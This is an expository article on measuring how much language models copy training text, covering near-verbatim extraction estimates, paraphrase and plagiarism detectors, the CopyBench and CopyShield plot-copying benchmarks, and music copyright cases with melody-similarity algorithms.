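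Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, extended this to near copies. If s is the true continuation, p the prompt and ε the number of edits allowed, the near-verbatim probability is the sum over every continuation v within that distance:

P(near copy) = Σ P(v | p), for all v with edit distance(v, s) ≤ ε

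For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B has a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation. Greedy decoding doesn't produce it, because a slightly different version is more probable, at 14.8%. The chance of producing a continuation within five token edits of the original is at least 71.6%.

Adding up the probabilities of all near-verbatim versions is difficult because there are so many. With Llama's vocabulary, even two substitutions in a 50-token passage allow more than a trillion variants. Sampling outputs and counting the near copies works in principle, but it can take about 100,000 samples per passage to reliably estimate a probability near 0.001, the minimum that Cooper and colleagues counted as extraction.

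They used a form of beam search instead. At each step, the program extends the 20 most probable partial continuations by each of their 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the best 20. It ends with up to 800 complete continuations and their exact probabilities, and adds up the probabilities of those within the edit limit. The sum is a lower bound because the search may have dropped other near copies. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

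This shortcut works because the model assigns memorized text a high probability. If a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.87. Such a passage can differ from the model's most probable token at no more than nine of the 50 steps, so a search among the most probable tokens at each step is likely to find it.

Cooper and colleagues tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The rates at which they could extract a 50-token continuation were:

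| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing edits or measuring probabilities more than doubles the rate of exact matches under greedy decoding, and doing both roughly quadruples it. Rates stayed close to zero for 5,000 articles written after the model's training ended, so the looser criterion produced few false matches.

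The gain was larger in the biggest models. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *Gatsby* became extractable only when edits were allowed, compared with 76 for the 7B version. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact wording had a probability of zero because the test limits sampling to the 40 most probable tokens at each step. In one case the only difference was a space after a dash, and the near-verbatim probability was 0.777. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel, in which case the exact-match test was partly comparing its text with a different edition from the one it had memorized.

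### How much of this is just predictable text

A model can also give a high probability to text it has never seen, if the text is easy to guess. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text.

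With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the training passages. But the false-positive rate, estimated from the later articles, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be guesswork. For the next 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

To turn this comparison into a test, they rank each candidate passage s against N passages the model cannot have memorized:

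p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

To keep the false-positive rate to 0.1%, a tester claims memorization only when p(s) is at most 0.001. This guarantee holds only if the controls match the candidates in everything except having been in the training data. Short matches are more common than long ones, but they are weaker evidence of memorization. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting that rate, 2.64% of the 50-token continuations counted as memorized, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

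There is no large population of matched passages for books, so Cooper and colleagues compared each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author. They treated the most probable passage in the later book as the limit of what the model could guess. They first removed quotations from older works, which the model had had the chance to memorize. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the match for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", for example. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

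Most of that text would never appear in an output. The thresholds for the books were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to produce with 95% confidence. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% counting near copies with up to five edits. So the share of a book that the model has stored can be four or five times the share that its users will see.

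At the lowest threshold, the near-verbatim figure for the book is only 51.5%, below the 68.5% for exact text, even though every exact copy is also a near copy. This is because the program calculates the exact figure directly, while the near-verbatim figure is a lower bound from beam search, which misses very improbable text.

None of these methods measures close paraphrase. That would require adding up the probabilities of every sentence that means the same as the original, and a limit on edits can't identify those sentences. *Hubble* avoids the problem by using paraphrase pairs, whose two wordings are fixed in advance. For ordinary outputs, researchers have to go back to scoring the text a model produced, by meaning instead of wording.

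### Recognizing a paraphrase

The most common method compares the embeddings of two sentences, u and v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

A score near 1 means the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. "Boatman" and "ferryman" occur in similar contexts, so a good embedding model should place the ferryman sentence near its paraphrase and further from the parrot sentence. But embeddings can fail to distinguish clearly who did what, so "He kept her letters" and "She kept his letters" may have very similar embeddings.

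Entailment models are better suited to such differences. Developers train them on sentence pairs that people have labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Testing for paraphrase requires running the model in both directions, because a summary follows from its source but not the other way around. Applied strictly, this test can reject real paraphrases, such as one that replaces "ferryman" with "boatman", since not every boatman runs a ferry. A paraphrase classifier avoids that problem by learning from pairs that people have labeled as paraphrases or not.

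Scores for single sentences are weak evidence about a whole passage, so detectors also align the two texts. They pair each sentence of the output with the most similar sentence of the source, discard weak pairs and merge neighboring ones into longer stretches. In the close paraphrase of Osgood's story, every sentence pairs with the one in the same position in the original, and this matching order is itself evidence of paraphrase. A similar correspondence mattered in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline*, where the infringing abstracts followed the articles point by point. Alignment is harder when the rewriter has rearranged more of the text. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) notes that one reworded paragraph may draw on several source paragraphs, or several may draw on one, and that exact boundaries mean less as the wording changes more.

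In *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, Lee and colleagues built an early detector of this kind for GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. For each generated text, a search engine fetched the 10 most similar training documents, and an older plagiarism detector aligned the sentences by their weighted word counts. When the researchers checked the results by hand, only about half of the flagged paraphrases were correct. They added a paraphrase classifier and a rule that both sentences must contain the same names, dates and numbers, which raised the share to 88%. On two test sets, the detector found 72% and 79% of paraphrases, but only 41% and 30% of passages that condensed or expanded another text's ideas.

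The detector found verbatim copying in 0.65% of the texts that the small GPT-2 model generated with one common decoding rule, and paraphrase in 0.32%. Lee and colleagues then trained the model further on papers about COVID-19. Of its new outputs, 0.46% copied those papers verbatim and 5.48% paraphrased them. The verbatim and paraphrase rates are not strictly comparable, because a verbatim case needed a shared string of at least 256 characters, while a paraphrase needed to be only 150 characters long.

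A more basic problem is that the 5.48% may include sentences the model didn't copy. One of the paper's examples of paraphrase is a generated sentence saying that heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure raise the risk of severe COVID-19, which a great many papers say. The detector correctly found a training text with the same meaning, but this doesn't show that the model took the sentence from that text. Lee and colleagues had no control group of comparable papers outside the training data, so it's hard to say how much of the rate is copying.

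### Reworded copies and independent accounts

Suppose a newspaper reports:

> Fire destroyed the Harwick cannery early on Sunday, but all nine workers escaped.

A second reporter, who has not seen this, writes:

> Nobody was hurt when a blaze before dawn on Sunday gutted the cannery in Harwick, where nine people were on shift.

Someone else simply rewords the first report:

> A Sunday-morning blaze gutted Harwick's cannery; its nine staff got out unharmed.

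The independent account has a ROUGE-L score of 0.18 against the first report, and the reworded copy scores 0.16. A string measure therefore treats both as unrelated to the first report and misses the copy. An embedding model should place all three texts close together because they mean nearly the same thing, so it would flag the independent account as well as the copy. Using both scores doesn't distinguish the copy from the independent account, since both have low word overlap with the first report and high similarity in meaning.

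Plagiarism detectors have made both errors on a large scale in recent competitions. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test made from pairs of scientific papers on similar topics. The organizers replaced paragraphs in one paper with paraphrases of paragraphs from the other, written by one of three language models. A detector based on shared n-grams found only 8% of the plagiarized text. The best detector based on embeddings found 82%, but only 58% of the text it flagged was plagiarized. That figure falls to 45% if every case counts equally regardless of length.

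Detectors using embeddings from Llama and Qwen2 did worse. The test also contained genuine paragraphs that a language model had reworded without drawing on the other paper, and these detectors flagged them more often than the plagiarized ones, about twice as often with Llama. The organizers attribute this to the papers in each pair being so similar in subject that nearly everything in them looked alike. This is the cannery problem again, and it is likely to be common wherever many people write about the same facts.

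Matching words can still help find the sources of paraphrased text. At the 2026 competition, detectors had to search a collection of 100,000 papers for the two to four behind each of 200 machine-written articles. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the true sources appear nearer the top of the detector's list. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.553 for BM25, a standard search formula that gives extra weight to rare words, and 0.391 for the embedding model that had done best the year before. Technical terms often survive paraphrasing, and in physics or computer science a handful of them can identify a paper. The winning team searched with one sentence at a time, combined BM25 with embeddings and scored 0.799.

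The test probably helped BM25 because the organizers had selected articles that still contained recognizable traces of their sources. On a second set of 543 articles without that selection, BM25's lead over the embedding model shrank to 0.477 against 0.450. Some of those articles may have kept so little of their sources that the organizers were unsure whether they were plagiarism. BM25's advantage may also be smaller in fiction, which has fewer technical terms than physics, although an odd name or object, such as Osgood's ham, could help it in the same way as a technical term.

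The same ambiguity affects attempts to remove memorized text from models. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that reduced exact reproduction in Pythia-2.8B, a small research model. At a weak setting, the share of outputs that were not exact copies but had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original rose from 0.307 to 0.356. Some of these may have been former exact copies with a word or two changed, which would mean the method achieved little in those cases. Others may have been on the same subject. The paper acknowledges that its score can't distinguish leaked training text from legitimate similarity.

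Facts are a particular problem because a model can learn them without storing any one account of them. In experiments with *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of invented facts and texts for studying memorization, models often learned a fact without memorizing any of the documents that stated it. A chatbot's report of the cannery fire could therefore match a newspaper article in every detail without paraphrasing it.

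Greiner-Petter and colleagues also tried a detector that looked only at numbers, assuming that language models rarely change them when paraphrasing. It scored 0.184 in the 2026 competition, well below the other baselines. Even when a number survives, it may not reveal the source, because separate sources can report the same fact, as when two reporters each count nine workers at a cannery.

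## Measuring copied plots and characters

Shared events and characters are better evidence of copying in fiction than in news, because fiction writers invent them. If two stories both have a recluse named Boo Radley save Jem and Scout from Bob Ewell, one of them almost certainly derives from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

### How CopyBench works

CopyBench counts the events and characters that a generated story shares with a novel. Chen and colleagues chose 118 novels that are still in copyright and have a plot summary in CliffsNotes, a series of study guides. For each novel, the test runs as follows:

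1. GPT-4 reads the summary and lists the 20 most representative events in order, each as a short sentence that makes sense alone. It also lists the characters and their other names. The final lists average 19 events and 9 characters.
2. The model under test receives an early event as the opening of a story, such as "Scout Finch narrates her childhood in Maycomb, Alabama", and continues it for about 500 words.
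3. A program cuts the story into segments of 128 tokens. Flan-T5-XL, an older language model from Google, checks each segment against each event on the list. If any segment supports the event, the event counts.
4. The program searches the story for the characters' names. Any exact match with a first name, last name or alias counts, unless the character was already in the opening.

A story counts as event copying if it contains at least five of the listed events, and as character copying if it contains at least three of the listed characters. The original paper says the overlap must exceed five events or three characters, but *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, gives the cutoffs as more than four and more than two.

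There are five openings per novel and three versions of the instructions per opening, which makes 1,770 prompts. All three versions ask for an original story, and two also say it should be distinct from existing copyrighted novels. A model that reaches the threshold has therefore repeated a book despite its instructions.

### What CopyBench found

The table gives the share of outputs above each threshold. "Instruct" is a version of the model that Meta trained further to follow requests. The filter, of the kind Ippolito and colleagues studied, blocks runs of words that occur in the source.

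| Model | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 5.9% for event copying by Llama 3 70B, but its introduction and results table both have 6.9%.

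The larger Llama model copied more on every measure. It copied events in about 122 stories, compared with about 41 for the smaller model. One novel can supply up to 15 of those stories, so a few famous books could account for much of the increase.

Chen and colleagues conclude that testing only for literal copying can miss reproduction by small models, which rarely repeat a novel's text but sometimes repeat its events and names. That conclusion is fair, but the rates for literal and non-literal copying are not on a common scale. The literal test uses a separate set of 16 books. It gives the model 200 words and counts only a nearly exact match with the next 50, whereas three first names are enough to count as character copying. With a looser literal threshold, the gap between the two rates would shrink and might reverse.

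The filter cut literal copying by 87% to 94% in three 70B models, while the event and character rates changed by no more than 5%. This is expected, because a model can retell an event in new words, and a name is too short to trigger the filter. Telling Llama 3 70B not to copy from copyrighted works also had little effect. Its literal copying rate rose slightly to 11.0%, its event rate fell to 5.9%, and its character rate barely changed.

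GPT-4-Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5-Turbo but more events and characters. A company could produce this pattern by filtering exact copies out of the model's output, without removing anything from the model itself. Chen and colleagues caution that proprietary models may have such protections.

Further training to follow instructions had mixed effects. It reduced all three rates in Llama 3 70B, but one openly documented version of Llama 2 13B copied events in 1.5% of stories, up from 0.3% before the training. That version also wrote more fluently, scoring 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.0 before. It may have copied more events because it was better at continuing the story it was given, which would bring its text closer to the book.

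All the models in the table are versions from early 2024, far behind current ones. Later reruns have also used open models. *ParaPO* trained Tulu 3 8B to prefer paraphrases of memorized passages to the original wording. On the literal test, the model's closest continuation went from an exact copy to a ROUGE-L score of 0.46. Event copying fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, or from 36 stories to 22, while character copying rose from 5.9% to 6.4%. The training rewards rewording memorized text, so it does not discourage copying a plot.

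*Anchored Decoding* (2026) had more success in a small rerun of the character test with Llama 3.1 70B. Its method keeps the large model's word choices close to those of a much smaller model that its developers consider safe. It balanced fluent writing with fewer copied names better than the other methods compared.

*ISACL* (2025) used CopyBench's data to test whether a model's internal activity can predict copying. The predictions were less accurate for events and characters than for literal text. But the researchers labeled their training examples by ROUGE score, which measures shared wording, so the labels may not have reliably indicated which stories copied a plot.

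### How accurate the counts are

To check the event detector, annotators read 82 stories by Llama 2 70B and two of its tuned versions, and marked which listed events and characters each story contained. The detector found 87% of the events that the annotators found, but 32% of its detections were events they said were absent. Name matching was much more accurate. It found 95% of the characters, and 7% of its detections were false. The F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, was 0.76 for events and 0.94 for characters.

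At these rates, a story with five detected events would contain three or four real ones on average. The researchers chose the 82 stories to cover the whole range of event scores, so real matches were more common than in ordinary output, where false detections would make up a larger share of detections. The annotators checked only the items on the list. They did not judge whether a story as a whole resembled the novel, which is closer to what a court would ask.

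In one of the paper's examples, a story follows the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird* from Atticus Finch's decision to defend Tom Robinson to the conviction and Tom's death while escaping from prison. The story scores four events and no characters, so it counts as neither event copying nor character copying. The character score is zero because the opening had already named Atticus, Scout and Tom. The opening had also mentioned Tom's defense, but that still counts as one of the four events.

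In a second story, Scout remembers her childhood summers. The program counted four characters and only one event. The story describes how the children met Dill, a boy who came every summer. That is the first event on the novel's list, but the program didn't count it, perhaps because the passage doesn't name Scout or the town.

The event threshold is also more likely to flag a summary than a detailed scene. A 500-word story can include five major events of a novel only by summarizing them. One of the stories that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate poor fluency is little more than a list of plot points from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A story that reworked a single chapter of that novel in close detail might be counted as copying only one event.

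### What the counts leave out

The events on the list include the characters' names, so changing the names can hide a copied plot from both counts. For Osgood's story, a list in CopyBench's format might be:

1. Osgood sells his brother's horse for eleven pounds and a ham.
2. The horse walks home.
3. Osgood sells the horse again for less.
4. Osgood eats the ham standing up.
5. Osgood's brother comes up the lane without the horse.

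The story of Wim's donkey keeps the double sale, but none of these sentences is true of it. All five are true of this one:

> Osgood's brother came up the lane without the horse, which had bolted at the fair. By evening it had walked home. The next day Osgood sold it for him for eleven pounds and a ham. He bought it back when his brother wept, and sold it again for less when his brother stopped weeping. They ate the ham standing up.

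This story leaves out the original's swindle. In the original, the horse's return makes the second sale possible, and that sale leaves the brother without a horse. In this story, the horse comes home before anyone has sold it, and Osgood sells it on his brother's behalf. CopyBench does not score the order of events or their causes, so this story gets full marks while Wim's gets none.

Names have the opposite problem, because a match can mean very little. The list for *To Kill a Mockingbird* includes Tom, Bob and Jack, so an unrelated story with characters of those names would count as copying Harper Lee's characters. A name search would also miss Atticus if a model called him Henry but kept him a lawyer and a widower with two children. Judge Hand tied the protection of a character to how fully the author had developed it, which a name search can't measure.

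Unusual names are good evidence of where a story came from. If the opening given to a model mentions only Scout Finch and Maycomb, and the model adds Jem, Dill and Calpurnia, it is very unlikely to have produced those names by chance. Like a fake street added to a map to detect copying, such names can help prove copying even if copyright doesn't protect them.

Matching names and events don't show that the model learned them from the novel. CliffsNotes summaries, reviews and school essays contain the same names and major events, and many of them are probably in the training data. Since CopyBench compares stories with events from a summary, it can't distinguish a model that memorized the book from one that only memorized its study guide. It also leaves out the dialogue and minor incidents that summaries omit, although these may be the most distinctive parts of a novel.

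The openings matter too, because they practically identify the book. Using them is a reasonable way to test what a model can reproduce, but it doesn't show how often someone who asks for a story about a small town would get Harper Lee's. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025), which counted shared characters as a sign that a model was imitating a novelist well, shows how much overlap can depend on the prompt. Of about four characters per novel, outputs shared 0.8 on average in the baseline condition and 1.4 when the prompt included both conceptual and linguistic cues.

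CopyBench also has no counterfactual baseline, which would require running the same prompts on a model that had never trained on the novels or on texts about them. The rate of coincidental matches is therefore unknown, but the weakest models' results give a rough upper limit for models that write like them. Llama 2 7B reached the event threshold in 0.2% of stories and the character threshold in 1.7%. A more capable model might produce more coincidental matches, because its stories develop the opening more coherently.

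### Comparing plots without a list of events

For *CopyShield*, a benchmark from September 2026, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on five public-domain novels until it could reproduce them. They then asked the model 200 questions, such as "Describe Jonathan Harker's first encounter with Count Dracula at the castle", and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each answer and the relevant passage.

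Their threshold has a clearer basis than CopyBench's five events. They measured the similarity between passages from the five novels and passages from five unrelated books, which averaged about 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.095. They then set the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average:

threshold = 0.33 + 3.09 × 0.095 ≈ 0.62

If the similarities follow a normal distribution, only one unrelated pair in 1,000 should score higher. With the unrounded values, the threshold was 0.625.

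Only 5% of the model's answers passed it. But three annotators, including a law student who specialized in intellectual property, also read 50 of the answers, looking for distinctive content from the source beyond a high-level summary. At least two of the three flagged 48% of these as possible non-literal reproduction. Alshehyari and colleagues acknowledge that their embedding score can't distinguish a harmless summary from a detailed paraphrase of the plot.

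The score can also be misleading about whether a defense works. After training meant to discourage copying, 5.5% of the answers passed the threshold, slightly more than before, while the annotators flagged 32%, down from 48%. Calibrating on unrelated books controlled false alarms but couldn't ensure that the score would detect retellings. The questions asked for the plot outright, so the 48% is not comparable with CopyBench's rates for stories that were supposed to be original.

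General-purpose embeddings may be the wrong tool. Hatzel and Biemann (2024), in *Story Embeddings*, trained a model to place retellings of the same story close together. Such a model is more likely to connect Wim's donkey with Osgood's horse. But it still gives only a single distance, which doesn't show whether the stories share a swindle, a village or a mood. A court that has to filter out unprotected elements needs to know which of these they share.

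AIStorySimilarity, which Jon Chun published in 2024, scores the similarity of stories separately for characters, plot, setting and themes, which it divides into 31 narrower features. Chun had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare Hollywood films using features it had first extracted from the scripts, the whole scripts, or what it had learned about the films in training. Chun then compared the scores with human evaluations.

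Ratings like these can detect a copied plot even when the names have changed, and a user can ignore the scores for elements that copyright doesn't protect. Themes would usually be the first scores to ignore, since two films about greed dividing a family share only an idea. The version that works from memory is of little use for checking a newly generated story, which the model can't remember. It may also repeat what critics have written about well-known pairs of films. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, whose framework also has a model rate plot and characters, says that AIStorySimilarity measures similarity between works but doesn't assess whether it is legally actionable.

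### What a better plot metric would include

Researchers who study stories for other reasons have already developed a more suitable definition of a shared plot. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition for programs that compare stories, defines narrative similarity by patterns of cause and progression and ignores names, objects and settings. The programs read plot summaries from Wikipedia and decide which of two stories is more like a third. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) asks annotators to consider a story's themes, outcomes and order of events.

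A metric for copied plots could borrow much of this. It would first replace names with roles, such as a seller, a relative who owns an animal, and two buyers. It would then record which events cause which others, and count how many of those links recur:

link overlap = (causal links of the source that recur in the output) / (all causal links of the source)

Osgood's story has two main links: the animal comes home, so the seller can sell it again, and the second buyer keeps it, so the owner arrives without it. The comparison now comes out the other way:

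| Compared with Osgood's story | Listed events | Names | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wim's donkey | 0 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| The bolted horse | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Characters would need a similar comparison, covering their goals, actions and relationships. The source lists should come from the novel itself, so that they include the smaller incidents a study guide skips. The same prompts should also go to a model that was never trained on the book, to show how many links recur by chance.

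Even then, a high score could be misleading. In both the play and the film in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a secret marriage between two families sets the fathers quarreling. The causal links match once roles replace the names, yet Hand found the shared material too general to protect. A metric would have to give such stock sequences less weight and report the level of detail at which two plots agree. Wim's story matches Osgood's on the third rung of the ladder of abstractions and on almost nothing below it. Separate scores for each rung would show this, but a judge would still have to decide which rung counts.

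## How music experts and melody algorithms compare songs

Melodies are easier to compare than plots because a tune is a sequence of separate notes. An expert can line up two songs, and a program can count the matching notes. But as with fiction, much of what two songs share may be common material that nobody owns, and counting matches doesn't distinguish that material from the rest.

Pitch is how high or low a note sounds, and an interval is the distance between two pitches, measured in semitones, the steps between neighboring keys on a piano. Rhythm is the pattern of long and short notes. Metre is the regular cycle of strong and weak beats, which written music divides into bars. Harmony is the effect of notes sounding together, usually as chords. A song's key is the set of pitches it mostly uses, centered on a home note called the tonic. Moving a song to another key changes every pitch but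 keeps the intervals the same, so people can recognize "Happy Birthday" whether it starts high or low.

### Comparing two phrases by hand

Forensic musicologists are music scholars who compare songs for lawsuits. Suppose one is comparing two invented eight-note phrases, the first in C major and the second in D major. Each note lasts one beat, so each phrase fills two bars of four beats.

The musicologist first transcribes both phrases, then transposes the second into the key of the first:

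| | Bar 1 | Bar 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First phrase | G G E A | G E D C |
| Second phrase, as written | A A F♯ B | B A F♯ D |
| Second phrase, moved to C | G G E A | A G E C |

As written, the phrases don't have the same pitch on any beat. When transposed to the same key, they match on five of the eight beats, or 62.5%.

The next step is to align the notes. The second phrase repeats its A, which pushes the following G and E back by one place. If the musicologist allows gaps, the phrases line up like this:

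| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phrase | G | G | E | A | – | G | E | D | C |
| Second phrase | G | G | E | A | A | G | E | – | C |

Now seven of the eight notes match, or 87.5%. The rhythm is also the same, but the later G and E are delayed by one beat in the second phrase, so the G is no longer on the strong first beat of the bar. The 87.5% figure may therefore overstate how alike the two tunes sound.

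Finally, the musicologist searches earlier music for whatever the two phrases share. The first six notes of the first phrase are the opening of "Ring Around the Rosie", and the second phrase has the same six notes with one repeated. Apart from those notes, the phrases share only a final C, which is how many tunes in C major end.

An expert could therefore report a match of 0%, 62.5%, 87.5% or almost nothing without making an arithmetic error. The University of Oregon textbook chapter *How much copying is too much?* explains that a plaintiff's experts try to show that the shared elements could only have come from copying. It adds that courts don't expect a complete checklist of protected elements, because every piece combines the elements of music differently.

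### What courts did with the evidence

In 2015, a jury found that "Blurred Lines" by Pharrell Williams and Robin Thicke infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". The Ninth Circuit's *Pharrell Williams v. Frankie Gaye* (2018) describes the experts' disagreement. Judith Finell, a musicologist working for Gaye's heirs, identified a "constellation" of eight similarities, including the signature phrase, the hooks, the bass melodies and the choice of percussion. Sandy Wilbur, the musicologist for Williams and Thicke, disputed all eight.

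The experts disagreed partly about what was in Gaye's song. The trial judge held that, under the 1909 copyright law, the heirs could rely only on the sheet music deposited with the Copyright Office. An unknown transcriber had made those six pages from Gaye's recording. Before the trial, the judge filtered out elements that Wilbur said were missing from the pages, such as the backup vocals, the descending bass line and the keyboard rhythms. He also removed similarities that copyright doesn't protect, including the use of a cowbell. That left disputes over the signature phrases, hooks, bass lines, chords, harmonic structures and vocal melodies.

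The filtering was not fully applied at trial. Finell told the jury that the descending bass line and the keyboard rhythms were in the sheet music after all. Ingrid Monson, a Harvard professor who also testified for the heirs, played mash-ups of the two songs to show that their melodies and harmonies fit together. The jury did not hear Gaye's commercial recording. The court eventually awarded his heirs about $5.3 million and half of the future songwriting and publishing revenue.

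Two of the three appeal judges upheld the verdict against Williams and Thicke, mostly on procedural grounds. The standard they applied allowed a new trial only if no evidence at all supported the verdict. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented, arguing that the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm. She pointed out that Williams and Thicke didn't dispute the similarities Finell had found but denied that they amounted to infringement. In her view, Finell had compared short patterns out of context, like matching two pointillist paintings by a few flecks of similar color. The majority didn't decide which expert was right, so the ruling only weakly supports Finell's method.

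*Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* was about the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" and an eight-bar passage from "Taurus", an earlier song by the band Spirit. According to the opinion, the "Taurus" passage includes five descending notes of a chromatic scale, which moves by semitones. "Stairway" also descends chromatically, but it has a simultaneous rising line, and its arpeggios (chords played one note at a time) use different pitches.

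According to LexBlog, the plaintiff's expert, Alexander Stewart, conceded that chromatic scales and arpeggios are common. He based his case on the two songs' descending lines, which both skip the note E, return to the tonic, A, and have the same note durations. Lawrence Ferrara, Led Zeppelin's expert, called the two compositions completely distinct. Frankfurt Kurnit's *R.I.P. Inverse Ratio Rule* (2020) reports that the jury found Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the songs were not substantially similar.

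In *Skidmore v. Zeppelin*, a Ninth Circuit panel ordered a new trial, but a larger panel restored the verdict in 2020. A composer can sometimes protect an original selection and arrangement of common elements, but the court held that the plaintiff had not presented that theory at trial. According to Finnegan's *No Need to Wonder Anymore* (2020), the court treated descending chromatic scales and arpeggios as material that no composer can own, like the note B-flat.

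*Gray v. Hudson* tested the argument about combinations more directly. In 2019, a jury found that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" infringed "Joyful Noise", a song by the Christian rapper Marcus Gray. The dispute was over an ostinato, a short repeating figure. With the notes of the scale numbered up from the tonic, both figures begin 3-3-3-3-2-2 in an even rhythm. Gray's expert, Todd Decker, accepted that no single shared element was enough, but argued that the combination was. Ferrara, now testifying for Perry's side, found the elements in earlier music. "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" begins with the same six scale degrees, though in a major key.

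*Copyright Infringement Analysis in Music* (Christian, 2021) cites the verdicts against Perry and Thicke as examples of large awards over very basic similarities. By then, the trial judge had overturned the verdict against Perry, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2022 that the shared material was too conventional to protect. At least six of the eight notes in the Perry case match (at least 75%), so it is a clear case of many matching notes without infringement.

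In *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran*, a company with a stake in Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" sued over Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud". Its claim rested on a four-chord progression and the timing of the chord changes, some of which come slightly ahead of the beat. The court did not consider the bass and drums in Gaye's recording because the deposited sheet music did not include them. The company's expert said the combination of chords and timing was distinctive, while Sheeran's side pointed to earlier songs that had used both. In 2024, the Second Circuit upheld the lower court's decision to rule for Sheeran without a trial, because even the combination was too common to protect.

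In the last two cases, the experts disagreed more about whether anyone could own the combination of notes or chords than about which ones matched. A similarity score mostly measures the matches, which the experts agreed on.

### Algorithms for comparing melodies

The simplest algorithms automate the alignment step. Edit distance works for notes as it does for words. The edit distance between the two invented phrases in C major is 2, because adding an A and removing the D turns the first into the second. In this basic form, replacing a note with its neighbor adds as much to the distance as replacing it with a much higher or lower one.

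Percent melodic identity (PMI) is closer to the musicologist's count. Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, adapted it from methods that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. A program moves both melodies to the same key, gives every note the same length and finds the best alignment. If ID is the number of identical notes in that alignment, and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two melodies:

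PMI = 100 × ID / ((L₁ + L₂) / 2)

This gives 87.5% for the invented phrases. The score would be the same if the second phrase had a completely different rhythm, because the program discards note lengths. The program also counts the notes from "Ring Around the Rosie" in full.

Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) tried to deal with common material by giving rare patterns more weight. Their method cuts a melody into short sequences of intervals, much as a text measure cuts sentences into n-grams. It then checks how many melodies in a large collection contain each pattern. The weight of a pattern τ is:

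weight(τ) = log(number of melodies in the collection / number that contain τ)

For example, "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins with a repeated note followed by a leap of seven semitones, a pattern with a weight of 1.57. A repeated note followed by a step down of two semitones is much more common and has a weight of only 0.16, so a match on that pattern counts about a tenth as much.

To compare a plaintiff's melody s with a defendant's melody t, the program adds up these weights. Let f(s ∩ t) be the total weight of the patterns that both contain, f(s \ t) the total for those only in s, and f(t \ s) the total for those only in t:

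similarity = f(s ∩ t) / (f(s ∩ t) + α × f(s \ t) + β × f(t \ s))

The settings α and β determine which song serves as the reference. With α = 1 and β = 0, the score is the weighted share of the plaintiff's melody that also appears in the defendant's, no matter how much else the defendant's melody contains.

Pendzich and Müllensiefen list nine different two-interval patterns in the opening of "Twinkle", with weights that add up to 5.26. A tune that shared only the two rarest would score 2.93/5.26, or 0.56, while one that shared only the five most common would score 0.21. The full method averages over patterns of one to four intervals, but rare patterns still count for more than common ones.

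*Singing from the same sheet* (Müllensiefen and Cason, 2012) connects each part of this formula to British copyright law. Low weights for common patterns correspond to the rule that commonplace ideas get no protection. Using the plaintiff's song as the reference reflects the rule that a copied part is judged by its importance to the plaintiff's work, not the defendant's. The weights come from about 14,000 pop songs, which stand in for what an experienced listener would know.

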